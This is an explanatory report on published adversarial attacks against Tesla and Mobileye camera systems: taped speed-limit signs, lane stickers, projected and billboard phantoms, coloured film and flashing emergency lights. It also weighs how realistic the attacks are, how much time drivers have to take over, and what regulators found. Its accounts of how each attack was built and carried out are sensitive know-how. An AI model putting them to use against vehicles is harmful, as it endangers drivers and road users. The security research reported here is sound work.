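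How serious the Tesla's mistake was depends on whether the pictures contained the word "STOP". In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Sato's method to generate pictures with and without the word. With it, the pictures fooled eight research detectors 45.8% of the time on average, but 68% of the people surveyed also took them for real stop signs. Without it, the detectors' rate fell to 15.3% and the people's to 26%. If the Tesla was reacting mainly to pictures that still read "STOP", many people would make the same mistake, which is the objection Mobileye raised against McAfee's tape. However, the team was presenting its own method as better than Sato's, and may not have run Sato's with suitable settings.

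Ma and colleagues' own method searches for a picture that a sign detector reports as the chosen sign. The picture must also match a description of something harmless, such as a ghost or a panda, according to a second network that scores how well pictures match text. The search leaves out the parts of the description that people use to recognise the sign, above all the lettering. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the results for real signs, and 41% thought them likely to appear in daily life. People therefore mistake them for real signs less often than Sato's pictures with lettering, but most would still find them odd.

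The team printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and drove two production cars past them, ten times in each scenario, on a sunny afternoon. Some posters stood directly in front of the car and others off to the side. Someone in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs, the team moved the car away and made sure the previous sign was no longer in its memory, as Wang and colleagues had recommended. In 97% of the runs, a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" warning appeared on the dashboard or central screen. The team did not disclose the brands, so these results can't be tied to Tesla or Mobileye either.

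This result is expected if the car uses spatial memorization, since a fake then has to fool it only once per drive. It is not directly comparable with the 6.67% for hiding attacks, because the cars, signs and attack methods all differed. Ma and colleagues' picture was also more effective than Zhao's fake stop sign, succeeding about five times as often on research detectors.

The production cars only displayed the wrong signs. The team reported that its fake stop sign made a simulated car stop needlessly in all ten trials. The same simulated car never stopped for the older fakes, because it detected them too late.

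Much of this newer evidence comes from the same small group of researchers. Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, and Ningfei Wang both worked on the two diffusion studies and the four-car test, which Wang led. The three studies therefore support each other less than studies from unconnected laboratories would.

### Printed speed limits and a coloured film

Two earlier tests used other methods on production cars. In 2019, before McAfee published its tape result, engineers at Harman International, a car electronics supplier, tested altered speed-limit signs on a track in the Negev desert. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* describes how they computed grey patterns that look like wear or sun damage, each meant to make the car read a particular wrong limit.

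The engineers expected fewer than 5% of the altered signs to work on a car they knew nothing about, so they tested about 1,500 of them on a screen first. They showed the signs on a television to a camera connected to a second classifier, which they had not used to design the patterns. Roughly 100 signs fooled it from more than 90% of the viewing positions, and the engineers chose by hand which of these to print at full size.

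They then drove a car of unnamed make past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h for several laps and read its output from the CAN bus. About 40% of the signs fooled the car's recognition system, and those signs worked on almost every lap. Some made the car read the intended wrong limit, and others froze the whole sign-recognition function for about a minute, which the engineers also counted as success. Because the signs had already survived a strict selection, the 40% is not the success rate for an average altered sign, but it does show that a patient attacker with a television can find signs that work. The car is now at least seven years old.

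In the other test, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, stuck plain coloured film over the front camera of a Tesla Model X. With cyan film, the car's screen showed a red traffic light as green. With red film, the car failed to detect a stop sign. Colour filtering probably explains much of both results, since cyan film blocks red light and red film makes white lettering look as red as the sign around it.

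The film is the only attack in this section that requires the attacker to touch the car. Zolfi and colleagues suggested that someone in the supply chain might attach it. Their main attack used a nearly transparent sticker with a few blurred coloured spots, computed to hide stop signs and leave other objects visible. It hid about 42% of stop signs from a research detector, which still found nearly 80% of the other objects. They tested only the plain film on the Tesla, not this sticker.

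### Flashing lights through a Tesla's camera

Ben Nassi's group returned to Tesla cameras with *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether the flashing lights on emergency vehicles could hide them from the software. US regulators had been investigating 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked police cars, fire engines or ambulances. Investigators had named distracted drivers as a main cause, but had not explained why the cars failed to react.

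Researchers used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a parked Honda Civic fitted with red and blue emergency lights, first with the lights off and then with them flashing. They ran the recording through four publicly available detectors. With the lights off, the detectors identified the Honda as a car with more than 90% confidence. With the lights flashing, the confidence fluctuated, and in three of the detectors it dropped below 40% at times. In the most extreme pair of frames, it fell from 98% to 3%.

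Further tests support the idea that the lights caused this. One detector's confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, matching the rhythm that a light sensor measured from the same lamps. The effect also appeared in recordings from another carmaker's camera, five add-on driver-assistance cameras and a phone. It was strongest in the dark, when the flare from the lamps washes out the colours of the car beneath them.

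However, the researchers used a Tesla camera without access to Tesla's detector, and they warned that their findings might not match the real causes of the crashes. The study shows that a Tesla camera can record a scene that confuses common research software, but it is unknown whether Tesla's software would also fail to detect the car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a US regulator, gave the idea some support when it told the team that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had responded wrongly to flashing emergency lights.

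The flicker also hides the car only in some frames, so a system that kept earlier detections for long enough could still track the car. Feldman and colleagues tried three standard object trackers, and none made up for the lost detections. But the sign tests show that carmakers sometimes build systems that keep detections much longer than standard trackers do. If Teslas kept detections of parked vehicles the way C2 to C4 kept detections of signs, flashing lights alone would be unlikely to hide a fire engine.

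The group proposed Caracetamol, a fix that removes the flare from each frame before a retrained copy of the detector processes it. The original detector keeps running on the original frame, so the car keeps its usual detections. On videos of real emergency vehicles, the average confidence of one detector rose from 50% to 71%. The improvement needed both steps, since removing the flare without retraining the detector slightly lowered its confidence.

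### The painted wall

In March 2025 Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, published a video of the best-known recent test, in which a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot drove through a wall painted to look like the road continuing behind it. A car with lidar stopped in front of the same wall. Unlike Nassi's phantoms, which faked obstacles, the painting hid a real one.

Viewers raised several objections. The lidar maker Luminar had supplied the rival car. The footage appeared to show Autopilot switching off just before the impact. Rober had used Autopilot, not Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver-assistance software, which also needs constant supervision.

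The first objection is a good reason to be cautious about the comparison, but it does not change what the Tesla did. The second makes little difference, because a car that had detected the wall would have started to brake much earlier. The third is the most serious for newer cars. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the test with Full Self-Driving switched on. A Model Y with the HW3 computer did not stop for his painted wall, but a Cybertruck with the newer HW4 did. The two vehicles had different cameras, computers and software versions, so the test cannot show which of these made the difference.

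## How realistic were the attack conditions?

The researchers used objects that anyone can buy, such as tape, stickers and small projectors. But they worked under favorable conditions, because they chose the car, the road, the speed and the functions that the driver had switched on, and someone attacking strangers controls few of these.

| Demonstration | Access needed to develop it | Access needed to carry it out | Visibility to people | Light and speed | Functions switched on | Trials reported | Worst result observed |
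|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiper image, HW2.5 Model S, Tencent Keen Security Lab | Root access to the Autopilot computer, to read the rain score | A screen in view of the fisheye camera | Obvious: a patterned picture on a television | Light not given; no test on a moving car | Automatic wipers | No number given | Wipers ran on dry glass |
| Fake lane, HW2.5 Model S, Tencent Keen Security Lab and Jing and colleagues | Root access, to read the lane map | Stickers on the road at an intersection | Small; neither team tested whether drivers notice them | Light not given; over 40 km/h in the 2021 drive | Autosteer | One drive described in each paper | Car entered the oncoming lane |
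| Taped sign, HW1 Model S and X, McAfee | Borrowed cars and a home-made sign classifier | Two inches of tape on a sign | Visible, though McAfee says many people missed it | Filmed car was rolling slowly at first | TACC, engaged by a double tap after the camera misread the sign | 43 with the single strip, 25 of them misread as 85 | Car sped up to about 50 mph before the driver braked |
| Projected phantom, HW2.5 Model X, Nassi and colleagues | Use of a car; no knowledge of its software | A projector costing $200 to $300, near the road | Plain to anyone looking | Night; 18 mph in the pedestrian test | Cruise control, or Autosteer for the lane lines | One drive described for the pedestrian | Car followed false lane lines until the driver took over |
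| Billboard phantom, HW3 Model X, Nassi and colleagues | Use of a car, to learn how long a sign must last | Control of a digital billboard; the researchers used their own television | Half a second or less, in a corner of the screen | Neither given | Autopilot | One | Car stopped in the middle of the road |

### Costly to find, cheap to repeat

Developing an attack took far more time and access than carrying it out. Tencent Keen Security Lab needed full control of a Tesla's Autopilot computer to design its wiper image and its road markings, and McAfee's project lasted 18 months. Now that the results are published, others can repeat them with a television, some stickers or a strip of tape.

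A published attack can stop working, however, because Tesla updates its cars' software over the air. The stickers fooled version 2018.6.1, and someone copying the attack today could not tell in advance whether they would still produce a lane line. Jing and colleagues had root access, so they could run the lane detector on a computer, and they found their best marking in 87 runs. Without root access, each run would mean laying a sticker on the ground and checking the car's display. Someone with a rented Tesla might manage 87 such tests in a few days.

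McAfee's team spent much of its 18 months on its own classifier, so the tape attack itself took far less time. Colleagues lent the team their cars, and its tests on the Model X took four days. Someone who already had the idea of turning a 3 into an 8 would need little more than four days.

Phantoms take the least work to develop. Nassi's group used 24 videos, lasting from 1 to 24 seconds in one-second steps and totalling five minutes, to measure how long a stop sign has to stay visible. Phantoms should also be more likely than the stickers to keep working after software updates, because they are ordinary pictures. If Tesla retrains a network to recognise real stop signs more reliably, the network may well recognise pictures of them more reliably too, unless the training also teaches it to reject pictures.

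### What the researchers arranged

The Ben-Gurion University team tested on closed roads, on a campus road with the security department's approval, and, for its printed advertisement, in a closed car park. These settings were necessary for safety, but they also removed obstacles an attacker would face. On an ordinary road, a vehicle ahead may hide a picture projected on the asphalt, and TACC would already be adjusting its speed to that vehicle. Oncoming headlights would wash out the picture.

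The tests also used low speeds. The Mobileye 630 PRO recognised projected signs from about 5 to 16 metres away while the car approached at 25 km/h. A car covers those 11 metres in 1.6 seconds at 25 km/h and in 0.44 seconds at 90 km/h. The unit needed only an eighth of a second, so driving at 90 km/h would not by itself defeat the attack. It would leave less time to recover from a missed detection, though, and nobody has published the test at that speed.

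Some functions of the Mobileye unit do not work in the conditions that suit a projector. *bAdvertisement* explains that the unit's pedestrian warning works only in daylight, when a cheap projector is least effective. Its lane-departure warning works only above 55 km/h, and its warning about following too closely only above 30 km/h. At 25 km/h after dark, the unit could read signs but could not issue any of these warnings. The false sign readings are therefore good evidence about sign recognition, but no evidence about whether a projected person would trigger the pedestrian warning.

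The billboard test used a television in the middle of a road, whereas billboards stand to one side. This difference probably matters less, because real stop signs also stand to one side and a full-size billboard could show a much larger sign than the television did. The test did not include hacking a billboard, so how hard that would be remains an open question.

### Whose car would it be?

An attacker who leaves tape or stickers on a public road cannot choose which cars drive past. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that about 2.41 million Teslas from model years 2016 to 2024 are equipped with Full Self-Driving. The United States has roughly 280 million registered vehicles, so a road with 10,000 cars a day would carry about 86 of these Teslas daily, and more in places where Teslas are popular. Most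 of them are probably newer than the HW2.5 cars that followed the stickers and braked for the projected pedestrian.

The taped sign would affect far fewer cars. Stumpf estimated that about 50,000 Teslas were vulnerable to it, and even if all of them were in the United States, only about two a day would use the same road. The camera misread the sign in 58% of McAfee's tests, so it would misread the sign in about one of those two cars, and the driver would still have to double-tap the cruise-control lever at the right moment. The Register adds that Cadillac, Nissan, Audi and Volvo used the same Mobileye chip, but nobody is known to have tried the tape on their cars.

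The sticker attack works only on a Tesla whose driver has left Autosteer on while crossing that intersection from that direction. If one in ten of the 86 Teslas met this condition, the attack would reach about nine cars a day, provided the published markings still work on current software. They may not, since older attacks have a poor record on newer cars.

The billboard phantom has the widest reach of the five attacks. It fooled an HW3 car, it needs no contact with the road, and one screen faces every passing vehicle. It is uncertain how many vehicles would respond, because it is unclear which function made the test car stop.

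These numbers matter less to an attacker targeting a particular person. Nassi and colleagues listed two aims for their attacker: harming or manipulating one person's car, and causing trouble for many cars in an area. An attacker with the first aim can find out the person's car model, learn the car's usual route and test the attack on the same model. The attacker still has to be there when the right function is on, and cannot switch it on from outside.

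### Why not just remove the sign?

Someone who wants to cause indiscriminate harm has easier ways to do it than attacking a camera system. Taking down a stop sign or leaving a concrete block on the road endangers everyone who passes, including people in cars without a camera. Either would affect all 10,000 cars in the example above, whatever software version they run.

On their project website, Nassi and colleagues reply that phantoms, unlike other methods, let an attacker work remotely, without special expertise, for a few hundred dollars and without leaving evidence at the scene. They were comparing phantoms with other attacks on car cameras, but working remotely and leaving no evidence would also be advantages over using a stolen sign. Some of these advantages are real, though no single version of the attack has them all.

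A projector is cheap and simple, but it doesn't let the attacker work from very far away. The group's operator stood beside the road, and a weak projector must be close to the surface it lights. A drone would let the attacker stand further away, but someone may notice it hovering over the road.

An attacker can hack a billboard remotely, but this requires breaking into a computer, so the claim that the attack takes little expertise fails. *bAdvertisement* instead proposes entering a printing house's network with a deceptive email and altering an advertisement before it is printed, which the researchers consider easier than hacking a billboard. This method leaves physical evidence, however, because the altered poster stays on the back of a bus for as long as the campaign runs. Investigators could examine it, though it would lead them first to the printer.

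The claim about evidence is accurate for the scene, because nothing remains on the road once the projector is off, whereas tape stays on a sign until somebody removes it. However, the victim's car may hold a record. Tencent Keen Security Lab found that the Autopilot computer keeps copies of camera images in memory, and that a diagnostic program can select some of them and send them on. It is unknown whether that program would have saved the frames showing a phantom, but an attacker could not count on it missing them. Other drivers' dashboard cameras could also record the phantom.

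The website's comparison also overstates how difficult earlier attacks were. It lists full knowledge of the attacked model among their requirements, but McAfee did not have that knowledge of the EyeQ3, and its final attack was a strip of tape.

Phantoms still have a narrower advantage over removing a sign. They affect only cars with a driver-assistance system, and afterwards the event looks like a malfunction. That is useful to someone who wants one crash to pass as an accident, or who wants to damage a carmaker's reputation. It is less useful for the motives that the researchers suggested. *Phantom Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot* (2020), a digest of Wired's report by Americans for Ben-Gurion University, lists these as extortion, terrorism and pure mischief. An extortionist has to convince the victim that the attack was deliberate, and terrorists usually want people to know it. Hiding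 the method would not serve either aim, although it may help the attacker avoid arrest.

*bAdvertisement* also proposes less violent aims, such as using false speed limits or no-entry signs to create a traffic jam or push traffic onto chosen roads. This would rarely work on cars that only warn their drivers, who can see that the road is open. The idea fits cars that plan their own routes and obey signs, which the Mobileye unit does not do.

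In 2019, McAfee's Steve Povolny told Information Age that someone who used stickers to crash one partly automated car might hurt somebody but would achieve nothing fundamental beyond revealing the method. He expected attackers to have an incentive once there were large fleets of connected vehicles, because one attack could then hit many at once and disrupt a whole supply chain. This argument depends on cars sharing the same software, as Teslas of one hardware generation already largely do. But a misleading sign affects only the cars that pass it, so an attacker would need many signs, or a network of billboards, to reach a fleet.

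### Has anyone used these attacks maliciously?

Povolny also said in 2019 that there was no evidence of such attacks on cars in the real world, and that real attacks were probably "a good decade" away. When the tape result came out in February 2020, he told Beene it was "quite improbable" that attackers would try it before cars were truly autonomous. McAfee's post called the work "highly academic". These reassurances are more believable because McAfee sold security products and would have gained from an alarming answer.

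The evidence for it is thin, though. Povolny described no search of crash reports or police records. *bAdvertisement* (2022) lists only researchers' demonstrations in its survey of earlier attacks, but a survey of research papers would not normally include crimes. These statements are also several years old, so they cannot rule out a later case.

The lack of known cases is better evidence about attacks with tape or stickers than about attacks with projected images. Tape on a sign and stickers on a road stay where they are, so a road crew or the next driver could find them, and some cases would probably have come to light if such attacks had been common. A projected figure disappears, and a driver whose car brakes for it at night may see nothing or not understand what happened. That driver would probably report a fault in the car, and a few deliberate cases would be very hard to pick out among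 the many complaints of that kind.

### The same mistakes without an attacker

Cameras in these cars also misread harmless things. *bAdvertisement* cites a Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light and tried to slow down, and another that mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and slowed to a stop. The second case is an accidental version of the billboard attack, because the car stopped for a flat advertisement beside the road. It makes the result of the television test, which was a single run, more believable.

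In another example that the same paper presents as an attack, the researchers changed a winning number in a lottery advertisement from 35 to 30, and the Mobileye 630 PRO read it as a 30 km/h speed limit. The unit also read an unaltered 50 in the advertisement as a speed limit, so any lottery advertisement with a 50 in the same style might cause a false reading without tampering. In a separate test, the unit accepted a sign projected onto the leaves of a tree.

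These are anecdotes and do not give a rate. The best numbers come from complaints about what drivers call phantom braking, when a car slows for no visible reason. Despite the name, the cause need not be an image like the researchers' phantoms. On 16 February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into Model 3 and Model Y cars of model years 2021 and 2022 that slowed unexpectedly with cruise control engaged. It had received 354 complaints and put the number of cars at 416,000, according to Hawkins, in *Tesla's 'phantom braking' problem is now being investigated by the US government*. By June the number of complaints had reached 758, according to Hawkins, in *Tesla's 'phantom braking' problem is getting worse*.

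NHTSA closed the investigation in 2026 without a recall or requiring other action by Tesla. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, puts the final number of cars at nearly 695,000. The increase may reflect 2022 models that Tesla had not yet built when the investigation opened. Tesla had released software updates in early 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the closure. NHTSA judged that the updates had worked and that the demonstrated safety risk was low.

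The 45 reports for 2024, among 695,000 cars, amount to about one for every 15,000 cars. The true frequency must be higher, because few drivers write to a regulator about a brief slowdown, and fewer may bother as the cars age. Publicity also affects the count. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026), from the website CarComplaints, reports that complaints rose when Tesla stopped using radar in 2021 and relied on cameras alone, and also after the company announced a phantom-braking recall that year. The first increase fits with the camera having lost a useful check, but the second shows that news can prompt people to report, so the timing doesn't show how much the missing radar contributed.

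NHTSA closed the case because the cars had stayed in their lanes, none had come to a complete stop, and it saw no significant risk of rear-end collisions. Drivers had reported slowing by 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with no attacker present. The projected pedestrian slowed the Tesla by 4 mph from a much lower speed, which is milder than many of those events. The demonstrated attacks that made a car stop in the middle of the road or enter the oncoming lane were more serious than anything in the complaints.

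An attacker can also choose where to cause an error. Spontaneous errors are spread over millions of miles, and most happen where a brief slowdown does no harm. A person with a projector could wait at a bend until a lorry is close behind the target. So the complaint figures suggest how rarely the weakness affects ordinary drivers, but they are little help in judging how dangerous a deliberate phantom would be.

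Another NHTSA investigation concerns the opposite error, in which the car fails to detect something that is there. Unlike the phantom-braking investigation, this one began with reports of crashes. Opened in October 2024, it examined whether Full Self-Driving fails to detect that poor visibility has degraded its cameras, and so fails to warn the driver properly. Poor visibility can have the same effect as a hiding attack, the kind that mostly failed on the newer cars that Wang and colleagues tested. Fog or glare may therefore be a greater danger to a Tesla driver than stickers placed by an attacker.

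## Does a driver who can take over make the attacks harmless?

A driver who is watching the road makes the taped speed-limit sign nearly harmless, but has less chance of correcting a swerve into the oncoming lane and can do little about a needless emergency stop. The argument that all the attacks are harmless relies on the rules of Level 2, under which a supervising driver can brake or steer whenever the car makes a mistake, whether tape, a worn sign or low sun caused it. The driver doesn't need to know that anyone has attacked the car. Supervision is therefore a broader defence than any filter, since a filter for thin lane lines does nothing about a projected pedestrian. McAfee's researchers made this argument about their own attack, telling The Register that the driver "would probably realize the car was accelerating quickly" and would brake or switch off TACC.

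The tests give some support to the argument that a driver who can take over makes the attacks harmless. The drivers in McAfee's video and in the projected-lane test both took control before any harm was done. But both knew what was coming, so their reactions don't show how fast an ordinary driver would respond.

### How much time does a driver have?

A car at 35 mph covers 15.6 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react to something unexpected therefore travels about 23.5 metres before touching the brake. The full stopping distance is

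d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration, here 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Speed | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total | Kinetic energy compared with 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 mph | 23.5 m | 17.5 m | 41 m | 1 |
| 50 mph | 33.5 m | 35.7 m | 69 m | 2.0 |
| 85 mph | 57.0 m | 103.1 m | 160 m | 5.9 |

At 85 mph on a street built for 35, a driver would need almost four times the distance to stop, but the car takes time to reach that speed. If TACC accelerates at a brisk 2 m/s², it needs about 11 seconds and 300 metres. A driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds starts braking at 42 mph. One who looks away for five seconds starts braking at 57 mph, when the car has 2.7 times its original kinetic energy. That is already dangerous near a crossing. The tape has its full effect only if the driver doesn't intervene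 for around ten seconds.

In McAfee's demonstration, the driver has just double-tapped the lever to switch on cruise control, so he or she is probably paying attention. But the driver also expects the car to speed up, so the first second or two may feel normal.

### A swerve and a needless stop

The sticker attack leaves the driver much less time. If the car accelerates sideways at 2 m/s², it takes about half a second to move 0.29 metres, which Sato and colleagues considered enough to leave a lane. After 1.5 seconds it has moved 2.25 metres and is drifting sideways at 3 m/s. Even if the driver then steers back twice as hard, the car drifts about another metre and ends up about a lane's width off course. In the first 1.5 seconds, an oncoming car also comes 33 metres closer if both cars are doing 40 km/h.

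A driver with both hands on the wheel could react sooner, because they would feel it turn before the car had gone far. Nobody intervened in the 2021 crossroads drive, so the test doesn't show how well a driver could have corrected the swerve.

Steering back can also go wrong, because turning the wheel against Autosteer switched it off but could leave TACC running. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports 55 crashes in which the driver seemed to have cancelled Autosteer this way without meaning to or without knowing it. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds later. A driver who pulls the car out of the oncoming lane is less likely to be confused about who is steering, but the car may still be holding its speed.

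When a phantom makes the car brake, the danger is being hit from behind. For example, a Tesla and the car behind it might both be travelling at 35 mph, one second, or 15.6 metres, apart. If the Tesla brakes at 7 m/s² and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, that driver would need a gap of 23.5 metres to avoid hitting the Tesla. The Tesla's driver could press the accelerator, but if they also take 1.5 seconds to react, the car has already lost 23 mph and the gap has halved.

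Pressing the accelerator also requires the driver to be sure that nobody is in the road. The driver can at least look at a projected figure, but if a stop sign flashed on a billboard for half a second, the driver may have no idea why the car is stopping, and the sensible response is to let it brake. Supervision works best when braking is the driver's safe response. The projected pedestrian caused only mild braking, which an attentive driver behind could easily handle. Nassi's group did not report how hard the car braked for the billboard.

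### Do drivers watch the road?

All these figures assume that the driver is watching the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by US insurers, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested that assumption in two month-long studies. In one, 29 volunteers drove with Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. They were distracted 30% of the time, which the researchers called "exceedingly high", according to Malay Mail (2024). IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that they were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using the system than when driving without it. Some grew more distracted over the month, and others were more distracted from the start.

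The Tesla study followed 14 people who had never used partial automation for a month as they drove a 2020 Model 3. According to IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology*, the car reminded them to pay attention whenever a torque sensor in the steering wheel did not detect their hands. Over more than 12,000 miles they triggered 3,858 reminders, roughly one every three miles, and took about three seconds on average to respond, usually by nudging the wheel. Many learned the timing of the reminders well enough to stop them from escalating, and some used this to continue whatever was distracting them.

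Three seconds is twice the reaction time in the calculation above, but it doesn't measure how long a takeover takes. The drivers were answering a familiar prompt and only had to nudge the wheel, not work out what had gone wrong and correct it. During an attack the car may give no prompt, because software that treats a false lane line as real has detected no problem. With 14 drivers, the study is too small to show how Tesla owners in general behave, but it does show how a driver can satisfy the car's check without watching the road.

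Crash records also suggest that a driver who can take over does not always prevent a crash. In June 2022 NHTSA described eleven crashes in which most drivers appeared to have complied with the car's hands-on-wheel check. Nine of the eleven cars gave no visual or audible alert until the last minute before the collision, and four gave none during the final period of Autopilot use.

NHTSA's larger analysis covered 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 211 of them the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. Investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was at least five seconds in 59 of these, including 19 where it was at least ten. In the 135 crashes where investigators could reconstruct the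 driver's actions, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

These percentages describe crashes, so they don't measure how often drivers fail to take over. A driver who takes over in time leaves no crash to investigate. Missing data is also why NHTSA avoided a simple comparison of crash rates. Tesla mostly learns of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. But the analysis does show that a hazard in plain view does not always make a Level 2 driver act. Five seconds is about how long a car misled by the taped sign would take to speed up from 35 to 57 mph.

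### The recall of December 2023

Tesla filed a recall of all its cars with Autopilot, about two million in the United States, on 12 December 2023. It conceded in the filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA called the underlying problem a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency also found Tesla an outlier among makers of Level 2 systems, because it combined weak checks on the driver with a system drivers could use almost anywhere. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer briefly and then resumed lane-centring, whereas Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off.

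NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy, a software update. Two bear directly on the sticker attack. The update made the driver-attention checks stricter when the car approaches traffic controls off the highway, which would include many intersections. It also added an option to start Autopilot with a single pull of the lever. With that option on, steering against Autosteer also cancels TACC. The other parts increased monitoring just after the driver engages Autopilot, suspended repeat offenders for a week, and made the warnings on the Model 3 and Model Y larger and easier to see.

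NHTSA soon doubted that the recall was enough. On 25 April 2024 it opened an inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), after finding 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal collisions of the kind described above. In a preliminary test with the camera obscured, its engineers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The single-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could switch it on or off while driving.

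Twenty crashes among two million cars are hard to interpret without knowing how many miles those cars drove. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage of cars with and without the update, which would allow a proper comparison, but the inquiry appears to be still open and has produced no comparison. Installation is no longer an obstacle, since Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

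Full Self-Driving, which the recall inquiry did not cover, has its own attention checks, and Tesla can tighten or loosen them with an update. The release notes for version 15, reprinted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list better monitoring of drivers who wear hats or sunglasses, but also "decreasing strictness in higher speed driver profiles". Tesla has therefore relaxed the check where a late takeover is most dangerous, because crash energy rises with the square of speed. The car may also warn drivers too late. In March 2026 NHTSA escalated its investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility over nine crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers quickly enough to take control, according to Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). Tesla told the regulator that newer software would have prevented three of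 them.

Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal crashes in US federal filings, but redactions in the public records make it hard for outsiders to judge what the drivers were doing.

### With nobody in the driver's seat

The takeover argument does not apply to a car without a driver, and Tesla now runs such cars. Its robotaxi service began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with safety operators on board, and the company removed them in January 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put the first Cybercabs, two-seat cars without a permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator, into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA opened an audit of their safety certification the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).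 Public rides in Dallas followed on 19 November, and Tesla has invited some customers to buy a Cybercab for delivery from December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

The service is still small. Texas registration data showed just over 400 autonomous Teslas in Austin and far fewer elsewhere, including 24 in Fort Worth. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* reports that the cars had driven nearly two million miles without supervision by the end of September, mostly on slower roads inside fixed zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a person still drives. Tesla may let customers' own cars join the network in the second quarter of 2027, inside the same zones. Cars with the HW3 computer, the generation in the car that stopped for the billboard, can't run unsupervised.

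A driverless car sets its own speed, so it doesn't need the double tap that limited the tape attack. If a Cybercab misread a speed limit, its passenger would have no pedal to correct the speed. A driverless car that stops for a phantom sign might stay stopped, whereas a driver would notice the road was clear and move on. Low speeds reduce the danger somewhat, since a car at 25 mph has about half the kinetic energy it has at 35.

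None of the published attacks targeted a robotaxi, so it is unknown whether they would work on today's software. The petition behind NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) alleges that Tesla robotaxis drive too fast past schools, and gives three video links as evidence. If the petition is right, speed errors already go uncorrected on the road, even without an attacker. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate.

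Povolny told Fortune in 2020 that he hoped makers would have dealt with flaws like the taped sign by the time cars were truly autonomous. Mobileye said such cars would not depend on the camera alone. Its statement, preserved in News Sniffer's *Hackers trick Tesla into breaking speed limit by 50mph*, listed maps built from many vehicles' data among the other sources. A car could use such maps to detect the taped sign or the false lane, but not to check whether a pedestrian is really there. That requires a second kind of sensor, and Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone.

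Mobileye has not yet put its approach to this test in a service of its own. It plans to launch a robotaxi service in a US city in 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*). Volkswagen's mobility company MOIA already uses Mobileye's self-driving technology (InsideEVs, *Mobileye, Supplier Of Robotaxi Tech, Is Launching Its Own Robotaxi Fleet*).

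## How did Tesla and Mobileye respond?

Tesla fixed the software flaw that had let Keen Security Lab into its Autopilot computer. For the attacks through the camera, neither Tesla nor Mobileye announced a fix for cars already on the road. Tesla mostly answered that a driver can take over, and Mobileye that its system had no flaw. Both companies have changed their products a good deal since then, and at least one change gave attackers a new target.

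### Three replies to Keen Security Lab

The Register's *FYI* (2019) dates Tencent Keen Security Lab's discoveries to 2017 and 2018. The lab published its three findings at the end of March 2019 and printed Tesla's reply to each.

Tesla responded to the wiper attack by pointing out that the researchers had put a television directly in front of the windscreen. It called this "not a real-world situation that drivers would face" and said it was neither a safety nor a security issue. Tesla added that the owner's manual describes the automatic setting as a beta feature, and that drivers can always choose a manual one. Tesla's description of the test is fair, but the beta label is a weaker defence, because warning owners that the function may be unreliable doesn't make it acceptable for a stranger to set it off.

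Tesla said that the researchers had changed the physical environment around the car by placing the stickers. It did not consider this a real-world concern, because the driver can override Autopilot with the steering wheel or the brakes and should always be ready to do so. That argument is weak for a sudden swerve, which leaves the driver very little time to react. Tesla did not dispute that the stickers had misled the car, or promise to change its lane detection.

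Only the third reply, on the gamepad steering, mentioned a fix. Tesla said it had repaired the "primary vulnerability" with security updates in 2017 and 2018, both released before the group reported this research. These updates addressed the software intrusion, not the road stickers or the picture on the screen. In Tesla's fuller statement to The Register, a spokesperson treated "the rest of the findings" separately, as cases of someone artificially altering the car's surroundings.

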